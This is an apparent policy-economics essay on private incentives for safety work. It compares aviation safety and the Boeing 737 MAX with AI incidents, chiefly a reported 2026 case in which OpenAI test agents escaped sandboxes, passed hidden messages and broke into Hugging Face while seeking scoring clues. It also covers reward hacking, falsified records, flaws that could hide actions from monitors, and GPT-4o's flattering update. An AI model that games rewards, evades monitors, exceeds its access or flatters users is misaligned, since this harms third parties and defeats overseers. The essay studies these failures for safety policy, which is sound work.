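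**Confidential reporting** grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain and killed all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has run the programme since 1976 with FAA money. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes warnings. Pilots who report an unintentional violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty. An airline could collect reports from its own pilots, as United did, but it could not make its competitors do the same.

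**Shared data** lets airlines find dangers before an accident happens. Since 2007 the FAA has paid for a system, run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation, that combines flight recordings and safety reports from many airlines. Airlines contribute data on condition that nobody uses it to punish or embarrass them.

In Rose's sample, the average airline had a fatal accident about once every six years, too rarely for it to learn much from its own record. Pooling the records of 35 airlines gives almost six accidents a year. But an airline that paid for the whole pooling system would give most of the benefit to its competitors. They have some reason to contribute, because a crash can frighten passengers away from all airlines. Savage reports that in Taiwan, an airline that had a crash lost about 22% of its traffic for two and a half months, and demand for other airlines fell by 5%.

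Public money also helped improve training. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) suggests that work begun in the 1970s helped produce the excellent American safety record of the early 1980s. That work included cockpit resource management, which teaches crews to speak up and share tasks. NASA researchers had studied how crews made errors, and the agency held an influential workshop on the subject for airlines in 1979. Airlines could have trained their crews without NASA, but they would have had less evidence about what to teach.

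### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new version of the Airbus A320 that burned less fuel. It responded by putting larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines sat higher and farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down.

MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing could have made MCAS compare both sensors, as it does now.

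Airlines wanted a safe aircraft, but they also wanted to avoid the cost of retraining pilots. Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training. Boeing left the MCAS flight-control software out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's approval, and withheld from the agency how powerful the software had become. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf did much of the certification work.

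The safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. In 2017 Boeing also found that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, and it planned a fix for 2020.

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely. The next crew did not get a full account of what had happened. The following morning the same aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure and killed 157 more, bringing the total to 346.

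After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Boeing's direct costs came to about $20 billion, its chief executive lost his job, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. At the usual estimate of $10 million per life, the harm to the 346 victims would be about $3.5 billion. Boeing's own loss was several times that, so damage falling on outsiders can't be the main explanation for its decisions.

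A better explanation is that Boeing badly underestimated the risk. If it had expected to sell 5,000 aircraft and every buyer had negotiated the same discount as Southwest, requiring simulator training would have cost it $5 billion. To justify that on financial grounds alone, managers would have had to put the chance of a $20 billion disaster at 25% or more. If they had put it at 1%, the expected loss would have been only $200 million. Even a huge penalty does little to deter a company that doesn't believe the accident will happen, which makes independent measurement of the risk more valuable.

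Investors didn't see the danger either. Boeing's shares reached a record high on 1 March 2019, four months after the Lion Air crash. They fell by about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash, as one country after another grounded the aircraft. Much of the eventual $20 billion cost came from regulators stopping flights, so customers did not impose all of it. Airlines had few alternatives because Airbus had already sold years of production.

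MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time it detects a problem, and can't overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots must train for it in a simulator. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and gave the FAA more control over the company employees who do certification work.

These changes didn't fix Boeing's wider problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA limited production of the MAX. Nineteen aviation companies together lost an estimated $27 billion in market value. Every airline among them lost money, though none was to blame for the missing bolts.

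### Separating demand from regulation

As more people flew, governments built up the institutions that made flying safer, so the long fall in deaths can't show how much market pressure and regulation each contributed. American deregulation in 1978 separates the two a little, because it let airlines compete on fares and routes but left the FAA's safety rules in place. Large jet airlines had 36% fewer accidents per departure in 1979–1987 than in 1970–1978, according to Moses and Savage. Stronger competition did not stop safety from improving, though aircraft and training were also improving.

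The average also doesn't show that passengers who had to switch from large jets to small commuter airlines faced more than three times the risk of death. Accident rates on commuter airlines fell sharply over the following decade, after the government greatly strengthened their safety rules.

Differences between countries are larger. Savage reports that Barnett found a risk of death per flight from 2000 to 2007 of about 1 in 14 million in traditional first-world countries, 1 in 2 million in newly industrialized ones, and 1 in 800,000 in the rest of the developing world. Airlines everywhere buy many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, so aircraft design can't explain most of the seventeenfold gap between the first group and the last. But rich countries have both passengers who can pay more for safety and governments that can afford better inspectors, airports and air traffic control. No country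 has had a large modern airline industry with demanding passengers and no safety regulator, so nobody knows how safe such an industry would be.

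## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: repair after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic paid for large safety improvements without any grant. If companies always did this after a first accident, funders could leave such problems to them, as long as the first accident was never too bad.

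### Two months of missed warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have cut it off from the internet and from other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

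Agents that got stuck found ways to leave each other messages in a shared software service and then to get onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, running code on dozens of its servers and copying some private data. Agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

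The attack didn't even help the agents cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they reasoned that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but they decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage didn't know what staff had already seen. They had the service rebuilt, and the agents set up a new message board the same day.

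OpenAI was already using software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but not on these evaluations. It estimates that the version it was running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. The company also found that the instructions and software around the ordinary ChatGPT product made a model over a hundred times less likely to attack its surroundings in this test. OpenAI had a legitimate reason for leaving such protections off, which was to see what the models could do without them, but this gave customers better protection than the strangers whom a failed test might harm.

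OpenAI didn't need more research to switch on a monitor it already had. The agents' tendency to cheat is harder to fix. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program but exploited a flaw to copy the original, and earned a high reward. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's own example is an old game-playing agent that circled to collect points instead of finishing a boat race. Researchers have known about the problem for at least a decade, but neither companies nor outside researchers have solved it.

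### What the companies did

OpenAI described its first repairs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic described its own incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In July it reported that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside contractor's test environment wrongly gave them internet access. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident, from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

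| Date in 2026 | Company | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early April | Anthropic | Moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | General effort to strengthen its defences |
| Late July | OpenAI | Stops research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, then restarts them case by case | Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Slows development of Astra | Tests of Astra's hacking ability |
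| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and holds its largest run until 28 August | The break-in and Astra's test results |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Halts external cyber evaluations and pauses some training | Its own incidents |
| Late September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October | A further incident on 20 September |
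| Late September | OpenAI | Shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |

The last row is based on a Reuters report that cited The Wall Street Journal. In those tests, the model reportedly did not reliably stay within its permissions.

Some of these precautions came before any accident. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic began transferring staff around the time it decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI slowed its release under a safety policy dating from 2023. Companies can therefore act on a danger they have measured before it has hurt anyone. But OpenAI extended its monitoring to all such internal tests only after its agents had attacked another company.

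Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. With annual revenue of $40 billion, OpenAI would earn $15 million in a little over three hours. The delays to its research probably cost much more, but OpenAI gave no figure for them. At Anthropic, product teams paused work on new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

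Monitoring is the most revealing expense because a company can patch a software flaw once but has to decide every year to keep paying for monitoring, even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, so a company that spent $100 million running models in tests would pay another $20 million to monitor them.

### Whether the repairs worked

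*Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test modelled on the break-in, in which OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests when OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried to reach them.

That is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI was trying to fix. But a test based on one accident is a poor guide to future accidents. Even with no attempts in 300 tests, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred, and OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents at once.

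The next incident, on 20 September, took a different route: an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI contained it and paused training, then had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes and fixed the unknown flaws they found. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those cases may have been minor, but the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been only the most serious of many incidents.

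Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it calls the problem "unsettled science". It has added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking task with no permitted solution, but it expects monitoring and the prevention of reward hacking to get harder as models improve. METR wants independent investigators to ask whether a developer's planned fixes would remove the causes of an incident. The Decoder reports that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

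### Why OpenAI paid

Customers had little to do with the repair. The break-in did not affect OpenAI's customer data or interrupt its products, so customers had nothing to complain about. Press reports put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and, citing unnamed sources, near $70 billion at the end of September. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but neither is evidence that customers spent less because of the break-in.

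Legal action was a more obvious threat. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The agents had also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers. A developer has a strong private reason to fix a problem like that, regardless of what happens to anyone else. OpenAI gave a broader reason, calling the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI systems.

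The company made these improvements because it was frightened by its own agents, its regulators, or both. Those motives are hard to separate, but customer complaints did not drive the improvements as they had with hallucinations.

After OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic claimed that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. If a company expects rivals to use a slowdown against it in their advertising, it has a reason to keep quiet about slowing down, and perhaps a reason not to slow down at all.

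### The flattering GPT-4o update

An earlier failure at OpenAI did hurt its customers directly, and the company reversed it much faster. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering. The model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Users posted examples online, and on 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

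That May, OpenAI published an explanation. Its usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had also begun rewarding the model in training for users' thumbs-up ratings, and thought this had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

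Researchers had warned about sycophancy for more than two years. In 2022 a team at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants, and found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. That same year, researchers at Google published a simple training method that reduced sycophancy. More capable models also tended to be more sycophantic, so developers had no reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself.

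Another grant for sycophancy research in 2024 would therefore probably not have prevented the update. Outsiders had already invented the kind of test OpenAI needed to run, and the company promised to include sycophancy in its release checks only after the embarrassment. Published research may still have made the repair easier, since the company could start from known tests and a known cause.

Even here, customers wanted different things. Some users complained about the flattery, but thumbs-up ratings from others had helped cause it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 that August, so many people protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

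### The argument that outside safety work cancels itself out

According to an argument from September 2026, much outside safety funding achieves almost nothing, and the Hugging Face break-in made this more important to recognise. In this view, a company spends on safety until another dollar there would benefit it no more than another dollar spent on more capable models. If an outsider then pays for some of the same safety work, the company can cut its own safety spending and put the money into capabilities.

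The size of the cut depends on how closely the outside work resembles the company's own. Suppose the company wants safety work worth *S* to it, outsiders spend *g*, and each outside dollar replaces a fraction *θ* of a company dollar. The company will spend *S* − *θg*, so the total is

**S − θg + g = S + (1 − θ)g**

If the company wants $100 million of work and a foundation spends $10 million on perfect substitutes for it (*θ* = 1), the company cuts its budget to $90 million and the total stays at $100 million. If each outside dollar replaces only 40 cents of company spending (*θ* = 0.4), the company cuts its budget to $96 million and the total rises to $106 million. The share of the grant that adds to the total is 1 − *θ*, or 60% in the second case.

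For some work, outside funding plausibly replaces company spending almost entirely. If outsiders had offered to train OpenAI's models to refuse harmful commands, they would mostly have replaced work that OpenAI was going to do anyway. But before July OpenAI was not paying to monitor these evaluations, so an outside project that got the monitors running would not have displaced any of its spending.

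A company also can't easily provide independent scrutiny of itself. METR sent two of its own staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It published findings that outsiders had more reason to trust than the company's own account. In October, METR and Redwood also reported flaws that an earlier review had found in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

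METR's independence had limits. OpenAI decided what access to give and could remove non-public information from the report. METR also acknowledged considering whether harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators. Its work still added a lot to what OpenAI would have done alone.

Another part of the September argument is that safety effort works like a thermostat. Alarming incidents make companies and governments more careful, which leads to fewer incidents, and then they relax. If an outside researcher prevents a small incident, they get no warning and don't increase safety spending in response. For people who hope a serious scare will produce a treaty or strict regulation, preventing it could even do harm.

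The argument does not apply to research aimed at much more capable systems, ways of verifying a treaty, or political advocacy. It also depends on how powerful AI is. By this argument, visible failures are useful while AI systems are too weak to take over the world even without special controls, and companies might wait before installing strong controls, but once controls are the only thing preventing a takeover, they have to work.

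### Testing the thermostat

Events at OpenAI fit part of this account. The company didn't change course when staff saw forbidden messages in May or received an alert in June. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped training its most capable models when one research model got only limited internet access. The attack seems to have made the company more sensitive to smaller incidents.

But the missed warnings also weaken the case for leaving small failures alone. Small failures lead to corrections only if the people who can act learn about them, and the people who could have stopped the tests did not know what other staff had already seen. OpenAI had learned very little from the May incidents, so it would have lost little awareness by preventing them. Better reporting inside the company could have given it the same warning without an attack on anyone.

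Research can also supply warnings, as crash tests do for carmakers. When outsiders measure dangerous behaviour, they make it more visible, which should increase safety spending in the thermostat model. Proponents of the argument partly accept this, but worry that early detection might also prevent a bigger and more persuasive incident.

That trade only makes sense if the bigger incident stays survivable. Suppose that a security breach does $50 million of damage, but frightens companies into work that lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. The benefit is worth $100 million on average, so the breach does $50 million more good than harm. If there is also a chance *q* that the breach itself grows into a $1 trillion disaster, letting it happen is worthwhile only while

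**q × $1 trillion < $50 million, so q < 1 in 20,000**

These numbers are invented, but nobody could estimate a real risk to within one in 20,000. In July, OpenAI's monitoring didn't show how far its agents had gone until more than a week after they entered Hugging Face. METR also found small falsifications by the agents in about 7% of the agents' records it examined. A company that plans to let an AI system fail safely needs to know what the system is doing, and OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. The people who would be harmed also haven't agreed to serve as a warning to others.

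### When repair is enough

Repairing faults after they appear has a real advantage, which is that nobody wastes money on problems that turn out not to exist. The cost is the damage done in the meantime. If each failure does damage *L*, failures happen at a rate of *λ* a year, and a fix arrives *T* years after the first one, then

**expected damage before the fix = L × (1 + λT)**

A chatbot fault might do $10,000 of damage a hundred times a year and take a month to fix. The damage would total about $93,000, nearly all of it after the first failure, so the company could limit the loss by fixing the fault quickly. Spending millions to look for such faults in advance would be foolish.

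Now suppose a fault does $10 billion of damage once every ten years on average, and takes five years to fix after the first failure. The expected total is $15 billion, and two thirds of it comes from the first failure, which no later repair can prevent. Suppose researchers could prepare a fix in advance for $100 million. Even if they prepared fixes for ten suspected faults and only one proved real, they would spend $1 billion to avoid $15 billion of damage.

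| Case | Signs before serious harm | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Complaints within days | Mostly | About a day |
| Hugging Face break-in | Two months of missed signs | Partly, since companies can replace passwords but not recall copied data | Weeks for better containment, over ten years so far for reward hacking |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A dangerous flight the day before the first crash | No | 20 months before the FAA lifted its grounding order |
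| AI takeover | Possibly none that anyone recognises | No | Unknown |

The GPT-4o incident was a nearly ideal case for repair because the harm was visible and OpenAI still had the old model. The company could restore that version without understanding exactly what had gone wrong. It couldn't do the same with reward hacking because it had no earlier model of similar ability without the problem.

A developer can also stop using a faulty system until it has a fix. That reduces *λ* to zero and makes the company pay for the delay instead of leaving strangers to bear the risk. The grounding of the 737 MAX and OpenAI's pauses both did this. But a company can afford a two-week pause much more easily than a five-year one. If the research takes that long, the company will probably restart the system with better safeguards around the fault and hope they work.

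So the time needed to find a fix matters even when the first failure is survivable. A company is far more likely to wait for a fix if research cuts the time needed from five years to six months. But it has the most reason to pay for that research after an incident has stopped its work, when five years is already too long to wait. After the break-in, ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* called for public money for this kind of research. Starting early doesn't guarantee a solution, though, and a decade of work on reward hacking has not produced one.

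## Published research and fixes kept inside companies

When a company finds a way to make its AI more reliable, other developers could use the same method at little extra cost. Publishing the method makes it a public good, but if the company keeps it secret, only its own customers benefit. So even if one company would have developed the method without outside funding, other companies might not have had it.

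### Ten developers and one fix

Suppose a fix costs $5 million to develop and is worth $3 million to each of ten developers. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $2 million, so none will. If all ten split the cost, each would pay $500,000 and come out $2.5 million ahead. But a developer that refuses to pay still gets the fix if the other nine fund and publish it, and if enough developers wait for the others, nobody develops it.

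One developer could pay for reliability research and charge the others to use the results. Carmakers can do this with patents because they can take a rival's car apart and look for a copied part. It is much harder to prove that a rival has copied a training method.

Now suppose the fix is worth $6 million to each developer. Each will pay for it alone, as people who object to outside funding predict. But if all ten keep their work secret, they spend $50 million developing the same fix, and their total net gain is $10 million. If the first to find it publishes before the others start, the total net gain is $55 million. A small developer to which the fix is worth only $1 million will never have it unless somebody publishes it.

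### How much other companies gain from research

Economists call the effects of one company's research on other companies "spillovers." They are hard to measure because the same research helps some companies and hurts others. Companies that use similar technology learn from it, while companies that sell similar products lose customers to the company that did it.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects using data on American companies. They measured how close two companies are in technology by comparing the kinds of patents they hold. If *A* and *B* list the share of each company's patents in every technology class, then

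**closeness = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)**

The numerator multiplies the two companies' patent shares in each class and adds up the results. The denominator scales that sum so that identical mixes score 1 and mixes with no overlap score 0. For example, a company with half its patents in chips and half in batteries has a closeness of 0.71 to one that patents only chips. A similar formula, using sales in each industry, measures how directly two companies compete.

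Bloom and his co-authors found that the benefits of a company's research to other companies clearly outweighed the business they lost to it. The research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found a bigger gap. An extra dollar of research returned 13.6% to the company and 57.7% to society.

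When Lucking and his co-authors used changes in tax credits to isolate cause and effect, the estimated link between other companies' research and a company's market value shrank by two thirds, while the link with productivity stayed about the same.

Both studies cover research of every kind, so they are good evidence that companies generally spend too little on research, but they don't show how large the shortfall is for AI reliability. It could be smaller, because other companies learn less from a secret training method than from a patent, which has to describe the invention publicly. It could also be larger, because the studies used companies' sales, patents and market values, which don't record the accidents that research prevents among people who have no dealings with those companies.

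### What AI companies publish, and why

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The papers are about developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help people misuse it. The last column of the table gives the researchers' forecast of how much effort companies would put into each area.

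| Area | Papers | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (better ways to train on people's judgments) | 31 (39%) | Stays high |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Stays high |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Stays high |
| Power-seeking | 3 (4%) | Rises somewhat |
| Honesty | 3 (4%) | Rises somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | Stays low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Rises somewhat |
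| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 (1%) | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Stays low |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Rises somewhat |

The forecasts are based on three incentives. Safety research can improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three, since it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. Even in research on human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods with near-term benefits over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner.

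Robustness also does well on all three. Microsoft's hostile Sydney chatbot showed that a model's strange behavior can embarrass its owner. Regulators may demand proof of robustness for surgical robots and driverless cars, and customers will trust a robust system with more important work. Delaney and colleagues add that companies may keep much of their robustness research secret so that attackers can't study it, in which case the field would be even less neglected than it appears from ten papers. This supports Critch's view of the incentives, but it is a judgment about companies' motives, not a measurement of their spending.

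Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect three areas:

- **Model organisms** are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, to see whether safety methods remove it. The work could alarm the public or lead to new regulation. It could also help someone sue the company for negligence by showing that it knew of a danger. Liability law can therefore discourage companies from looking for problems.
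- **Multi-agent safety** deals with failures that arise when AI systems interact. If systems from several companies cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it. Google DeepMind had published relevant work that the search missed.
- **Safety by design** looks for alternatives to today's way of building AI, such as systems with a mathematical proof that the risk is below some limit. Any benefit is years away, and the first such systems might be less capable than ordinary ones.

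Two years later, the forecasts have proved partly right. Delaney and colleagues had said that companies would take up control if outsiders showed it was promising. Google DeepMind took up Redwood's work, as Shah described. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its internal coding agents and has published an account of how it does so. But the index also lists model organisms among the subjects on which staff from all three companies mentor outside researchers, so companies have not ignored that area.

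The forecasts left out the convictions of a company's leaders and staff. Anthropic's researchers pioneered model organisms, and Anthropic wrote about two thirds of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues thought this might reflect the company's values and history more than any commercial incentive. Employees' strong convictions can therefore lead to research that the market wouldn't pay for, though the company may stop funding it if competition gets tougher.

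Outside funding can be useful even in areas that already have many papers. Companies have good reasons to work on safety evaluations, but also an incentive to design tests that their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore saw value in outside funding for evaluations, however much companies spend.

### Little research on AI in everyday use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178 concern safety or reliability. These subjects account for 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' papers.

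Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for subjects where AI already in use could do serious harm. The figures below give each institution partial credit for a paper it shares with others. Universities published 3,578 papers on generative AI in total, and companies published 1,527.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
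| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Together these subjects account for only 4% of the companies' papers. About a third of those papers are on accuracy, the only subject on which companies published nearly as much as universities. Accuracy is also what customers complain about most directly, which fits well with the objection that customers already pay for reliable AI. Companies published far less on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer.

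The search probably missed some relevant papers, because it counted a paper as medical only if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. The universities' share was also low, at 6%, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation.

Another cause is unequal access to data. A company can read records of how its model behaves with millions of users, while outsiders mostly have to rely on lawsuits, press reports and a few released collections of conversations. Strauss and colleagues want companies to share some of these records, giving academics small samples, accredited auditors more and regulators the most. They think the companies would need some legal protection in return, much as airlines do when they pool flight data.

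Only four papers in the collection deal with moderation and filtering, which is the clearest sign that fixes stay inside companies. Filters that block harmful requests and answers are among the most common safeguards in commercial chatbots, so companies must know a great deal about which ones work.

### Newer counts

The Future of Life Institute counts research relevant to extreme risks from AI and excludes papers on hallucinations, the problem customers have the most reason to pay to have fixed.

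| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three leading companies published 22 of these papers in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 38 in 2025, and were on course for about 48 in 2026. Google DeepMind's number fell each year until 2025 and then rose. A different person compiled most of the list up to July 2025, so part of any later change may come from differences in how the papers were counted. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers, but they used different criteria, so their total can't be compared with these.

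Lennart Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* is less favorable to Anthropic. Finke used an AI model to classify 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The share classified as safety research was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But a commenter pointed out that the count missed much of Anthropic's safety work, which appears on a separate blog.

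Another commenter said that companies seldom publish research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company completes 20 safety papers and 80 capability papers a year. If it publishes all of them, safety papers make up 20% of its published work. If it withholds 60 of the capability papers, that share rises to 50%, though its research hasn't changed. The share of published work devoted to safety is therefore a poor measure of how much a company cares about safety.

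### Tighter publication rules, and some sharing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), some papers now had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked some papers. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

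These accounts all retell one newspaper story. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the story relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Other evidence fits the story. Strauss and colleagues found that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, though they also point to the company's shift from pure research to building the Gemini models. Finke wrote that safety researchers he knew at DeepMind found it harder to get permission to publish.

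Companies have also published less about the safety of particular products. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes complaints about the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta published similarly little about the safety of Llama 4. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

Rival companies share some safety work. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a pilot and published the findings, and their staff now mentor young safety researchers together. Google DeepMind offers outside researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, and in February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The leading companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up to help them cooperate on safety. Delaney and colleagues say that companies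 may hesitate to cooperate more closely for fear of breaking competition law or giving away trade secrets.

### What secrecy costs

When companies keep their findings secret, other developers can repeat their mistakes as well as their research. If OpenAI had told other developers in May 2026 about the forbidden messages between its test agents, they could have checked their own tests weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They might still have ignored the warning, as OpenAI's own staff largely did.

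Secrecy also changes what a research grant is worth. Suppose one of the ten developers already has the $5 million fix and keeps it secret. If a grant pays an outside team to rediscover the fix and publish it, the first developer learns nothing new, but the other nine gain $27 million. The additional share in the formula for counterfactual impact must therefore reflect who can use the result as well as whether anybody has found it. This is hard to estimate because funders usually can't see what companies already know.

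Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, depend heavily on published research. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai release such models, and the Future of Life Institute's count includes no papers from any of them. If OpenAI reduces false answers with a secret training method or a filter around ChatGPT, a hospital running a DeepSeek model on its own computers doesn't benefit. Strauss and colleagues note that even customers who connect their software directly to a company's model may not get all the safeguards in the company's chatbot.

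Publishing research helps open-weight models more with problems such as calibration than with problems such as refusing harmful requests. A hospital wants its model to be well calibrated and has no reason to undo that training, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download the same model and retrain it to stop refusing. Published research on refusals therefore protects the public less.

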